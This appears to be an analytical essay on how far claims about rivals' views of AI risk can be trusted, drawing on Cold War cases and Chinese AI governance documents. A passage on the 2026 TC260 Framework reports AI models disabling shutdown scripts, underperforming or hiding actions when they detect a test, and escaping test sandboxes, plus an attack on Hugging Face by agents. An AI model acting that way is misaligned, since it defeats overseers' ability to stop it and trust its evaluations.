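Fearon points out that a *costly signal* must be one that a government without the professed resolve might not want to send, such as mobilizing troops or making a public promise that would embarrass leaders at home if they broke it. Expense alone doesn't make an act a good signal. When China's cyberspace regulator held up chatbots for months in 2023, the delay hurt the companies, but a government that cared only about political content would have done the same. The delay is good evidence that Beijing will restrain companies, but weak evidence that it fears a catastrophe.

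Listeners can check some statements, so those statements are not cheap talk. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from claims that a speaker can make falsely at no direct cost to claims that others can verify. A speech about safety belongs near the first end, while test results that foreign inspectors can reproduce are close to the second.

Much of the evidence from AI diplomacy is fairly weak, because a state can easily produce it whether or not it takes AI risk seriously. A contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* (2026) mentions critics who say that Beijing has a "long history of dissembling" in arms control and would use AI talks to complain about export controls. The contributor grants that they may be right and notes that Foreign Ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese delegation to the 2024 talks in Geneva.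 That is some evidence of low interest, but Beijing could easily have sent technical experts, so their presence wouldn't have proved much either.

The same arithmetic applies to people who accuse a rival of indifference. If a lobbyist would make the accusation with a probability of 0.9 when it is true and 0.7 when it is false, it should raise a 50% estimate of indifference to only 56%. A diplomat whose career depends on talks with the rival would be more reluctant to make it. If her probabilities are 0.3 and 0.05, her accusation should raise the same 50% estimate to 86%.

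### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry nuclear warheads to America. American intelligence agencies soon estimated that the Soviets could have about 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged their fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Democrats accused President Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

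Satellite photographs ended the argument by showing that the United States was ahead in missiles. In September 1961, a new intelligence estimate put the Soviet force at between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower still.

Self-interest may have influenced the estimates. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new American missiles, gave some of the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave much lower ones. Still, analysts in each service may have believed their own numbers. They knew little about what Soviet factories were making, so they estimated what the factories could make, and politicians repeated those estimates as forecasts.

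Khrushchev's behaviour fits Fearon's theory well. He had few missiles and wanted the Americans to think he had many. His boasts did him no harm at first, but they helped Americans who wanted a larger arsenal than his.

Kennedy used the claim of a missile gap to attack Eisenhower's party and argue for more missiles. After the new estimate showed that the gap didn't exist, his administration continued a build-up that eventually gave the United States 1,000 Minuteman missiles. It might have built them even without the claim.

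### Did Soviet leaders think they could win a nuclear war?

In July 1977 the Harvard historian Richard Pipes made the belief claim about nuclear weapons in an article called "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear War". Many American strategists thought that neither side could win a nuclear war, because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Pipes denied that Soviet leaders shared this view. He argued that they expected the side with better preparations and a better strategy to win and to survive as a society, according to *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009). That October he told a Harvard audience that most of President Carter's officials were wrong to rely on the theory of mutual destruction, The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported.

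Pipes had already reached this conclusion in secret. In 1976 George Bush, then director of Central Intelligence, gave outside experts known as Team B access to classified information about Soviet forces and asked them for a rival assessment. The group, which included Pipes, concluded that Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war "could be fought and won". Since Pipes took the same position in a classified study and in a magazine, he was probably sincere.

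Pipes also had evidence. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Pipes* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986), he said that the Soviet Union had matched America's nuclear forces by 1969 and then kept building. It had also spent heavily on shelters and on missile defences around Moscow. He accused the CIA of "mirror imaging", or assuming that the other side thinks as you do. He did not say that Soviet leaders wanted a war.

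Pipes used the claim to argue against an agreement and for a new strategy. He lectured around the country against SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear weapons, and welcomed its failure in the Senate. He also supported Carter's Presidential Directive 59, which prepared the United States to fight a nuclear war by attacking military and political targets. If the Russians had a strategy for fighting such a war, he said, "we must have one too." But he thought the United States needed only to build defences and keep up with Soviet forces, not surpass them.

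The officials Hines interviewed described much more frightened leaders. In 1968 a Soviet missile institute told the defence minister that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told General Secretary Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens, then asked him to press a button to retaliate. According to General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked several times whether it was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in a nuclear exercise again.

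Pipes was partly right. Soviet leaders did seek superiority, and they never accepted that vulnerability was desirable. The defence minister, Andrei Grechko, wanted to be able to destroy American missiles before they could be launched. Danilevich admitted that until the early 1980s Soviet planners thought survival was possible, partly because officials kept the 1972 findings from circulating and adjusted later models to predict less destruction. The state also officially believed in victory, but Vitalii Tsygichko, a former military analyst, said it needed that belief for ideological reasons.

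Pipes mistakenly treated this doctrine as a guide to what the leaders expected. Brezhnev's public statements turned out to be a better guide. Time's *Soviet nuclear strategy has aroused U.S. suspicions* quotes him calling nuclear war "unwinnable" and "madness". Americans had good reason to discount these statements, since making them committed him to nothing, but they were close to what he seems to have thought in private. Americans were also right to be cautious about his 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first, because the Soviet military kept plans for striking first if an American attack seemed imminent.

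According to Hines, Soviet leaders kept building missiles despite their fear because weapons factories had enough political power to keep production going. The factories sometimes delivered weapons that the armed forces had not requested. American analysts looked for a military plan behind the build-up and concluded that there was one, which is the mistake Jervis warned about. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study that grew out of these interviews, was not entirely persuaded that the factories mattered so much.

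The interviews have other weaknesses. They took place years after the events, and retired officers have reasons to present themselves as peaceful. Burr and Savranskaya rely largely on the same interviews as Hines, so their agreement with him adds little evidence. But the officers admitted to plans to strike first and to altering studies, which they could have left out if they only wanted to look good.

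If Hines is right, the belief claim was mostly false, but something close to the response claim was true. Soviet leaders feared nuclear war but would probably have kept building missiles even if the United States had built fewer. He therefore doubts that American misjudgments did much to speed up the arms race.

He worried more about what they could have led to in a crisis. The United States also had plans to strike first if it saw the Soviet Union preparing to attack. According to a speech by KGB chairman Yuri Andropov, described in History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*, the agency's main task from 1981 was to watch for American preparations to attack. Each side might have attacked because it believed the other was about to.

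### Soviet biological weapons

Americans who distrusted Moscow were right about biological weapons. The United States gave up its own in 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned them but had no system of inspections. Soon afterwards, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in institutes that claimed to do civilian research.

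In 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. In 1989 a senior scientist from the Soviet biological weapons programme defected to Britain, and his account of its size surprised even Western intelligence agencies. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, and scientists who visited the city traced the deaths to a plume of spores from the laboratory.

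American opponents of arms control used Sverdlovsk to argue that Moscow cheated and that treaties without inspections were worthless. They were right about the cheating, and their argument about inspections was sound, but their other accusations were less reliable. In 1981 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for use in Southeast Asia, and most scientists who studied the "yellow rain" later concluded that it was bee droppings.

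Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, said that he and his colleagues believed the Americans were still making biological weapons in secret. He visited American sites in 1991 and found no sign of such work. The false claim about the United States had helped people in the Soviet Union justify breaking the treaty that banned these weapons.

When Washington learned of the Soviet cheating, it did not restart its own biological weapons programme, because it still held to its 1969 conclusion that it didn't need these weapons. Instead, it joined Britain in pressing Moscow to open its laboratories to visitors. In this case, the claim that a rival was cheating was true but still didn't justify racing.

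### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

In July 1997, before governments met in Kyoto to negotiate limits on greenhouse gases, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. The senators opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that would limit rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period. They predicted that emissions from developing countries could overtake those of the United States and other rich countries as early as 2015.

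They were right about emissions, and their forecast was even a little cautious. China alone overtook the United States in about 2006, and developing countries as a group passed the rich ones well before 2015. They were also right that the proposed agreement would exempt these countries, but the exemption was no secret. Governments had agreed in 1995 that rich countries, which had produced most of the past emissions, should act first.

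The exemption was therefore poor evidence that China or India didn't care about the climate. A government can believe in a danger and still think that others should act first. In a 2014 agreement with the United States, China committed to stopping the growth of its own emissions by about 2030. That commitment came 17 years after the Senate vote, and nobody can know whether an earlier American cut would have led China to make it sooner.

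President Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto agreement but never sent it to the Senate for approval. In 2001 President George W. Bush rejected it, citing the exemption for China and India and the cost to the American economy. But the earlier Senate resolution had passed unanimously, and some of the senators who voted for it wanted a stronger agreement that included developing countries. People who wanted every country to do more and people who wanted America to do nothing could therefore make the same complaint about other countries.

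### What four famous cases can show

Two of these claims were largely wrong and two were largely right, but that doesn't mean half of all such claims are true. People remember the missile gap claim because it was so wrong, and the Soviet laboratories because the deception was so large. Ordinary, half-true claims attract less attention. All four claims were also American. Soviet claims of this kind appear only where historians happened to find them while studying something else.

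Only Pipes made a claim about what a rival believed. The missile gap claim was about what the Soviet Union had built, and the dispute over biological weapons was about whether it kept its promises. The senators were arguing about who should bear the cost of reducing emissions. A good record on one of these questions is weak evidence of good judgment on the others.

The cases are more useful as counterexamples. Sverdlovsk contradicts the view that accusations of cheating are always propaganda, and the missile gap is a reason not to simply trust official warnings about a rival. Such disputes can also take a long time to settle. The United States used satellites to count the Soviet missiles within about four years, but Americans learned what Brezhnev had feared in 1972 only after the Cold War, when the officers who had watched him agreed to talk.

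## What do Chinese official documents say about catastrophic risk?

Since 2023, Chinese leaders, regulators and government researchers have published a good deal about the dangers of AI, some of it written for their own bureaucracy. Xi Jinping's private fears about AI may still stay hidden for as long as Brezhnev's fears did.

Political authority and legal force don't always go together in these texts. A speech by Xi or a decision of the Communist Party's Central Committee sets the direction for every ministry, but no regulator can fine a company for ignoring it. Regulators can enforce laws, ministry rules and mandatory national standards. They can't enforce TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, though they often turn its ideas into standards. Researchers at government think tanks have the least authority, but they explain their reasoning more fully than leaders do. So far, Chinese officials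 have written most about catastrophe in texts that regulators can't enforce.

### What the leaders have said

China's early statements came through diplomacy. In July 2023 its ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". That October the foreign ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative, which backed UN talks on an international institution to govern AI. Two weeks later China signed the Bletchley Declaration, whose signatories saw "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many such statements. MIRI, an American nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, picked statements that make China look willing to cooperate, but none of them committed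 China to anything outsiders could check.

In July 2024 the Central Committee included AI safety in a Party decision, which carries far more authority at home. The decision called for "instituting oversight systems to ensure AI safety", according to the translation in *AI Safety in China #20* by Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore. The clause appears in a passage on public safety, alongside measures on food, medicines, biosecurity and cybersecurity, so the committee probably had more than censorship in mind. But it is one clause in a very long programme of reform, and it doesn't mention any particular danger.

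At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that if countries continued their "reckless competition" over AI, the world would see a "gray rhino", meaning a large and obvious danger that people ignore. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes him as one of China's top seven officials. The warning also served China's interests, because a country that is behind gains if the leader agrees to stop racing. Still, it suggests that senior Chinese officials know the argument that racing adds to the danger.

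On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's 24 top officials, held its first study session on AI since 2018. Xi told them that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges" as well as opportunities. According to Concordia AI, the Chinese government had never used that phrase about AI before. He asked for systems to monitor the technology, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies. He also wanted China to gain a competitive edge through basic research and self-reliance in advanced chips and software.

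The published summary of the session doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or any other particular kind of AI, so the emergency Xi had in mind could be anything from a rogue system to widespread fake news. The guest lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision. According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, he warned at a conference that July that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement. It isn't public whether he told the Politburo the same thing.

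In January 2026 Xi warned the Politburo about losing control of future technologies in general. He was more specific about AI on 17 July, in his opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). He asked "How to get along with thinking machines?" and said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He promised a "fine steed" that would gallop "with both speed and stability", in contrast to the runaway horse Zhang Jun had feared. The first of his four recommendations was about development and the second about security. Near the end he called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

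Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies thinks this was Xi's first known mention of losing control of AI specifically. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she cautions that Chinese officials use "control" in several senses, including political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology. She isn't sure that the leaders share the worry about alignment. But Xi distinguished "inherent" risks, which come from flaws in the technology itself, from "secondary" ones, so he may have been thinking of systems that behave unpredictably.

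Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to the progress of Chinese models. Lu writes in the same collection that decision makers considered the safety of the underlying models a distant and minor concern while those models lagged. Now that the models are close to the frontier, China can't credibly claim to lead on AI without taking up other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the new tone is opportunistic. It could be sincere, since a country with weak models has less to fear from them.

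The foreign ministry's English summary of Xi's speech, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026), includes his line about human control but omits the one about loss of control. If Xi had included the omitted line mainly to impress foreigners, the ministry would have had good reason to repeat it. This is only weak evidence, because summaries of speeches often omit the closing remarks.

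### The Framework in 2024 and 2025

TC260's experts go into much more detail than the leaders. They wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to carry out the Global AI Governance Initiative, and have published a new edition every September since. They work under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Contributors to the second edition included government technical bodies, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

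The 2024 version of the Framework says it cannot rule out a future AI that obtains resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power, eventually competing with humans for control. The 2025 version adds that such a system might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, The Straits Times reports. The 2025 version also makes preventing loss of control a guiding principle. An expert commentary on the regulator's website explains this principle as a guard against threats to human survival and mentions the possibility of AI "breaking loose".

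According to Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework says people should keep the final decision at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The second edition also introduces a way to grade risks by how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* (2025) lists this grading among the main changes.

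The second edition also expresses more concern about weapons. The first edition had already addressed AI and biosecurity, and Concordia AI found in spring 2025 that other Chinese regulations and standards gave the subject little attention. The second edition warns that terrorists might use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It advises developers to remove sensitive material on these subjects from training data. This would help only in part. The second edition also raises concerns about systems that look up documents while answering a question, and these can find material that was never in their training data.

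The central government has been more selective about which AI risks it names. In November 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a white paper on arms control that called the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals an increasingly prominent risk. Its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber weapons don't mention dangers from AI. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that officials may have wanted to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had co-hosted. The white paper's narrower coverage is significant because a white paper has more authority than TC260's Framework.

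The passages on loss of control in the second edition were also tentative, since the people Sheehan asked about them hadn't made up their minds. The 2025 text is therefore good evidence that officials were considering the danger, but not that they had reached a view about how likely it was.

### What changed in the 2026 edition

TC260 released the third edition of its framework, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026 at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). In the preface, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of speeding up its own progress, as models learn, optimize and recursively improve themselves. It considers it an open question whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control, and it calls for vigilance.

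Kyle Chan had reported that Chinese policymakers expect rapid self-improvement but think it is a long way off. The drafters' use of "already" shows that they no longer treat self-improvement as only a future possibility, though they don't estimate when it might become dangerous.

They also discuss models that break rules to finish a task. Such a model might take system privileges and outside resources without permission, deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In a separate box, they describe cases reported by the AI industry:

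- After a user ordered a shutdown, some models kept working by changing or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some models that detected a test deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some models broke out of isolated test environments and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

The last case resembles the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, though TC260 names no company.

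The drafters conclude that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control a system, interrupt it or trust its safety tests. Doubt about the tests is a problem for China's own regulators, who rely heavily on testing, because a model that can recognize a test and hide a dangerous ability could pass without being safe. Officials who only wanted to reassure foreigners would have little reason to point out this weakness.

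Much of the other language in the third edition comes from Xi. The drafters refer to the four questions he asked in Shanghai and repeat his demand that AI always remain under human control, along with his list of laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. This shows that his words influence the bureaucracy, but it is not independent evidence of what the drafters believe. The box is better evidence of their views, because Xi had said nothing about shutdown scripts or models that cheat on tests.

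Among misuse risks, the preface gives cyberattacks the most attention. The drafters expect AI to let people with little skill carry out complex attacks, and even to build and spread cyber weapons that act on their own. They also warn that an agent with a legitimate task might decide on its own to attack another system, and in a severe case could cause a large incident without warning. Blocking criminals from using a model would not remove this second danger, because nobody would have asked the agent to attack.

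### Rules that companies must follow

Chinese regulators have been slower to put these concerns into binding rules. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the Cyberspace Administration did not rush to issue more binding law after the 2023 generative AI rules, and kept its influence partly through the yearly Framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reports that the first national standards on AI security, finished in 2025, dealt with current harms rather than the dangers of future frontier models. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 directs the state to strengthen AI risk monitoring but gives developers no specific new duties.

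In April 2026, ten government institutions, led by the industry ministry, required universities, research institutes and companies to set up ethics committees that review AI projects before they begin. Some high-risk projects need a second review by outside experts. An earlier draft had asked for committees only "where conditions permit", but the ministry removed that exception. Reviewers could use this system to stop a dangerous experiment, but in *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), Concordia AI expects the system's effect to depend on details officials have yet to settle.

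The rules on AI companions, in force since 15 July, bind companies but have little to do with catastrophic risk. They ban virtual partners for minors and require parental consent for users under 14. An earlier draft required a human to take over the conversation when a user showed signs of suicidal thinking. The regulator dropped that requirement, evidently to make the rules easier for companies to follow. In such cases, the final rules require companies to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

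Rules for agents address dangers closer to those that worry frontier researchers. In guidelines issued in May, three agencies listed "operational loss of control" as a risk and said that users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. TC260 had earlier published a 90-page report that identified 11 threats from agents and proposed eight new standards. Most of the threats are everyday problems such as data leaks and unauthorized tool use, but the report also recommended limits on what an agent may do by itself and ways for people to intervene.

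Officials are drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, said in The Standard that it would be the first of its kind in the world. It would turn at least some of the Framework's advice into law. How much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe depends on what regulators require. Requiring agents to keep records of their actions would help investigators after an accident, while requiring a reliable way to shut agents down could prevent some accidents.

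China still has no general AI law. The State Council announced one in 2023, but later plans from the legislature were vaguer. By April 2026 three groups of legal scholars had published model laws, while two articles in state media argued that a unified law was premature or too rigid for a fast-moving technology. In August, Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation.

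The lack of a comprehensive AI law is weak evidence that Beijing is indifferent, because the government can regulate AI without one, as it did with chatbots. But without such a law, at least one important power is in doubt. Zhou Hui, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or use of AI systems that threaten human survival. He rejects the idea that China can develop AI first and regulate it later. He also admits that Chinese lawyers disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive law.

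### Do the officials mean it?

Sceptics can reply that a Chinese official who writes about AI *anquan* may be thinking of the Party's security. Colville's article for the China Media Project describes how political control works in practice. Under the March 2025 standard, developers must test their models with at least 2,000 questions and update the questions at least once a month. A body that helped draft the standard also helped write a set of sample questions, and to answer them correctly a model may have to treat human rights advocacy as a threat to state power.

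Colville also asked some of the resulting chatbots, in English, about exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and instead praised the government's efforts to protect ethnic cultures. He concludes that parts of the official idea of safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Some Western safety researchers think AI could help authoritarian governments manipulate public opinion, and they consider this a catastrophic risk in itself. From their point of view, Chinese regulators are increasing that risk in the name of safety.

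The third edition of the Framework also supports a sceptical reading. It lists foreign export controls that cut China off from chips and software among the risks in AI's supply chain. Counting every mention of *anquan* risk as concern about catastrophe would therefore include a complaint about American trade policy.

Even "loss of control" can be ambiguous. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established Chinese definition of the term for AI. In ordinary use it can mean that a machine doesn't work as intended or that people can no longer manage it. An agent that deletes the wrong files is out of control in the first sense, but it doesn't threaten anyone's life. So the phrase "operational loss of control" in the May guidelines is, by itself, weak evidence that they address catastrophic risk.

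But these objections don't explain the box in the 2026 Framework that describes models disabling their own shutdown. A government can also want political control and fear runaway AI, since, as Sheehan and Singer point out, an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A government that worries about what chatbots say on Taiwan has good reason to worry about a system that ignores its orders. It is more likely to overlook the harm that an obedient system could do in the Party's hands.

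Another objection is that Chinese officials say such things for foreign audiences. That is a good reason to discount Ding's speech at Davos and the Bletchley Declaration, and to be careful with Xi's speech in Shanghai, where he was also promoting a new Chinese-led AI organization to developing countries. The objection is weaker for the 2024 Party decision, Xi's remarks to the Politburo, and an April 2025 article by State Security Minister Chen Yixin in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. Chen wrote that AI and other new technologies could reshape civilization, global power and the way states govern. He called for better risk assessment and complained that advanced countries were trying to stop others from catching up.

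Regulators have been more explicit. On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments and attack real systems. That month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that the regulator had also pointed to the risks of combining AI with biology.

The Framework is meant for both foreign and domestic readers. TC260 publishes it with an English translation. ETV Bharat reported that foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun cited the third edition the day after its release, when reporters asked about American warnings. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) presented it to English readers the following day. Yet Sheehan and Singer think that the second edition was mainly for domestic use. TC260 released it at China's cybersecurity week, although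 a UN meeting a week later would have been a much better place to promote it abroad. China used that meeting to promote a different AI initiative. Within four months of the first edition, TC260 had also drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out, which it wouldn't have needed to do just for good publicity.

On the public record, the belief claim is false if it means that nobody in the Chinese government thinks AI could cause a catastrophe. The evidence is strongest for the regulators and their technical advisers, who describe specific ways it could happen. It is weaker for Xi, who has warned of losing control of AI but hasn't explained what he means. A narrower version of the claim is more plausible. According to CNA, Chinese policymakers see AI as powerful but governable, and think standards and state supervision can contain its risks. People with this view can take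 the danger seriously and still think American fears of extinction are exaggerated.

### Where the danger ranks

The priority claim has better support. In November 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report on AI safety. CAICT researchers ranked risks by how severe and how likely they were, and by how mature the technology was. They gave "medium-low priority" to loss of control over artificial general intelligence, which they considered very severe but unlikely in the near term. They gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which they considered fairly mild but likely.

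This ranking depends heavily on the estimate of likelihood. In an invented example, a data leak does 1 unit of harm and has a 90% chance of happening, so its expected harm is 0.9. If loss of control would do 10,000 units of harm, its expected harm is lower only if its chance is below 0.009%, or about 1 in 11,000. The CAICT researchers gave no such numbers, and many people who fear AI would find a 1 in 11,000 chance far too low.

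The researchers could answer that regulators know how to prevent data leaks, while nobody yet knows what rule would restrain a system that doesn't exist. This is a sensible reason to write the rules on leaks first, but regulators would still need research on loss of control to find out what rule to write. The researchers did call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Concordia AI was surprised, though, that they didn't discuss biological, chemical or nuclear misuse, because CAICT's president had publicly stressed those dangers.

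CAICT's tests of AI models also became narrower. In April 2024 its safety benchmark included questions about whether models sought power or were hostile to humanity. A year later CAICT published results only on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. A benchmark can shrink for many reasons, including a lack of money or staff, but this change is hard to reconcile with growing alarm at CAICT about loss of control.

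CAICT doesn't speak for the whole government, and its ranking predates the events of 2026. By September of that year, the Cyberspace Administration was warning about models that break into real systems, and TC260 thought that AI had begun to speed up its own development. CAICT's researchers might rank the risk higher today. CAICT also answers to a different part of the government, the industry ministry, which exists partly to promote the industry.

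But even in the third edition of the Framework, TC260 makes promoting AI innovation the first priority. The same sentence gives development and security equal weight and describes preventing risk as both the starting point and the goal. No policy can follow all of these principles when they conflict, and both supporters and opponents of a strict rule could quote the sentence. TC260 may only have been repeating a formula, since Party leaders have long called economic development their first priority.

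The same sentence includes a promise to study common norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. The drafters also want prompt measures against risks to human survival, and in the same paragraph they ask regulators to leave new technologies room for mistakes. Companies can safely use that room for small mistakes they can correct, but it doesn't help with an AI that people can't shut down.

Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also found that control over political content had been the main force behind its binding AI rules. The priority claim is therefore probably right that Beijing ranks growth and political control above catastrophic risk. But regulators are already drafting a mandatory standard for agents, so the claim is overstated if it means that Beijing ranks the danger too low to act on.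 Zhou Hui's proposal would go further, but Beijing could easily pass a law letting the State Council halt dangerous projects and never use it. Halting a leading Chinese company's best model because of such a danger would be stronger evidence that Beijing takes it seriously, because China would be giving up something valuable.

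## What do Chinese researchers, companies and the public think and do about it?

Some of China's leading AI scientists have warned that people could lose control of AI, and they have signed statements with Western colleagues asking for firm limits. Chinese companies have promised to work on safety but publish little evidence that they do. Much of what English speakers know about both groups comes from Concordia AI. It promotes AI safety in China and co-wrote one of the safety frameworks it reports on, so it has reasons to view progress favorably.

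### What the scientists say

Andrew Yao, a professor at Tsinghua University, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. In 2024 he and Xue Lan wrote an article in the journal *Science* with Yoshua Bengio, the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and others. They warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and asked companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

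Zeng Yi, who founded the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, signed a 2023 statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Concordia AI, he also co-led a 2025 report that warned of risks to "even human survival".

Zheng Nanning, the Politburo's guest lecturer, spoke more directly about racing. In his July 2025 speech at the World AI Conference, where he warned about recursive self-improvement, he also said that a company or country that deployed AI faster might gain a temporary advantage, but would probably find the AI harder to understand and supervise. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* says he hadn't spoken publicly about such risks before. Only one of his slides dealt with safety, but he was speaking in China, at a conference the premier had just opened, and his argument applies to China as much as to the United States.

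Days earlier, Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying had met Hinton, Bengio and other foreign experts in Shanghai for the fourth of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The participants signed a statement. The "Shanghai Consensus" asks developers to show that their frontier systems are safe, governments to agree on red lines that others can verify, and funders to pay for research on systems that are safe by design. At earlier meetings the group had said most of the danger lay in the future, but this time they wrote that some existing systems have the ability and the tendency to undermine their makers' controls. Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company StepFun, also signed.

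The dialogues attract people who already worry about AI, so they can't show how common the worry is among Chinese researchers. Gao Wen and Gong Ke, who argued in Hong Kong that AI development should continue, are also senior figures. But the worried scientists have access to political leaders. Xue advises the State Council, and before the conference Yao and Hinton met Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo. The official summary of that meeting mentions safety but no particular danger.

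### An institute mainly for dealing with foreigners

Yao, Xue and Fu are also leading figures in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). They announced it in February 2025 on the fringes of the Paris summit, and presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States had set up. Concordia AI lists its eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation
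- three state-backed laboratories, the Beijing Academy of AI, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- two think tanks under the industry ministry, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development.

CnAISDA mostly represents China in international discussions and advises the government, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews. The British and American institutes, by contrast, test frontier models themselves. Some of CnAISDA's members also test models, for example to see whether the models would help someone make dangerous chemicals, but outsiders often can't judge how good those tests are.

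CnAISDA's relationship with the government was unclear at first. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, an official at China's main economic planning agency, confirmed that CnAISDA's members had founded it "with the support of the government". Singer and colleagues think the government backed it mainly to take part in global discussions. A coalition also spared officials from choosing one institution to lead on AI safety and put no new burden on Chinese developers.

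CnAISDA is therefore weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear a catastrophe, because a government that only wanted a role in international discussions might have supported the same body. It is better evidence that its founders are worried. Singer and colleagues found their concern genuine, and trace their influence to a small group of Chinese scientists who took up AI risk in the late 2010s. Those scientists persuaded officials that the subject was respectable partly by pointing to foreign meetings such as the Bletchley Park summit. If American politicians now treat the danger as a hoax, Chinese scientists lose one of their better arguments at home.

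### Safety research, and who pays for it

Chinese researchers published nearly 15 papers a month on the safety of frontier AI in the six months before May 2024, up from 6 a month in the previous seven months, according to Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). The count includes papers on large models or AI for scientific research to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. It leaves out work on smaller models, and so misses many papers relevant to safety.

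Concordia AI also identified 11 leading research groups, mostly at universities. To qualify, a group needed a senior author who had guided at least three of the papers. Alignment was the most popular subject, and few of the papers tried to explain what happens inside a model. Researchers at Tianjin University had begun testing whether models seek power.

The number of safety papers more than doubled, but research on large models was growing quickly overall at the time, so safety's share of it may not have risen. Counting papers also gives a minor paper on watermarks the same weight as a major one on deception.

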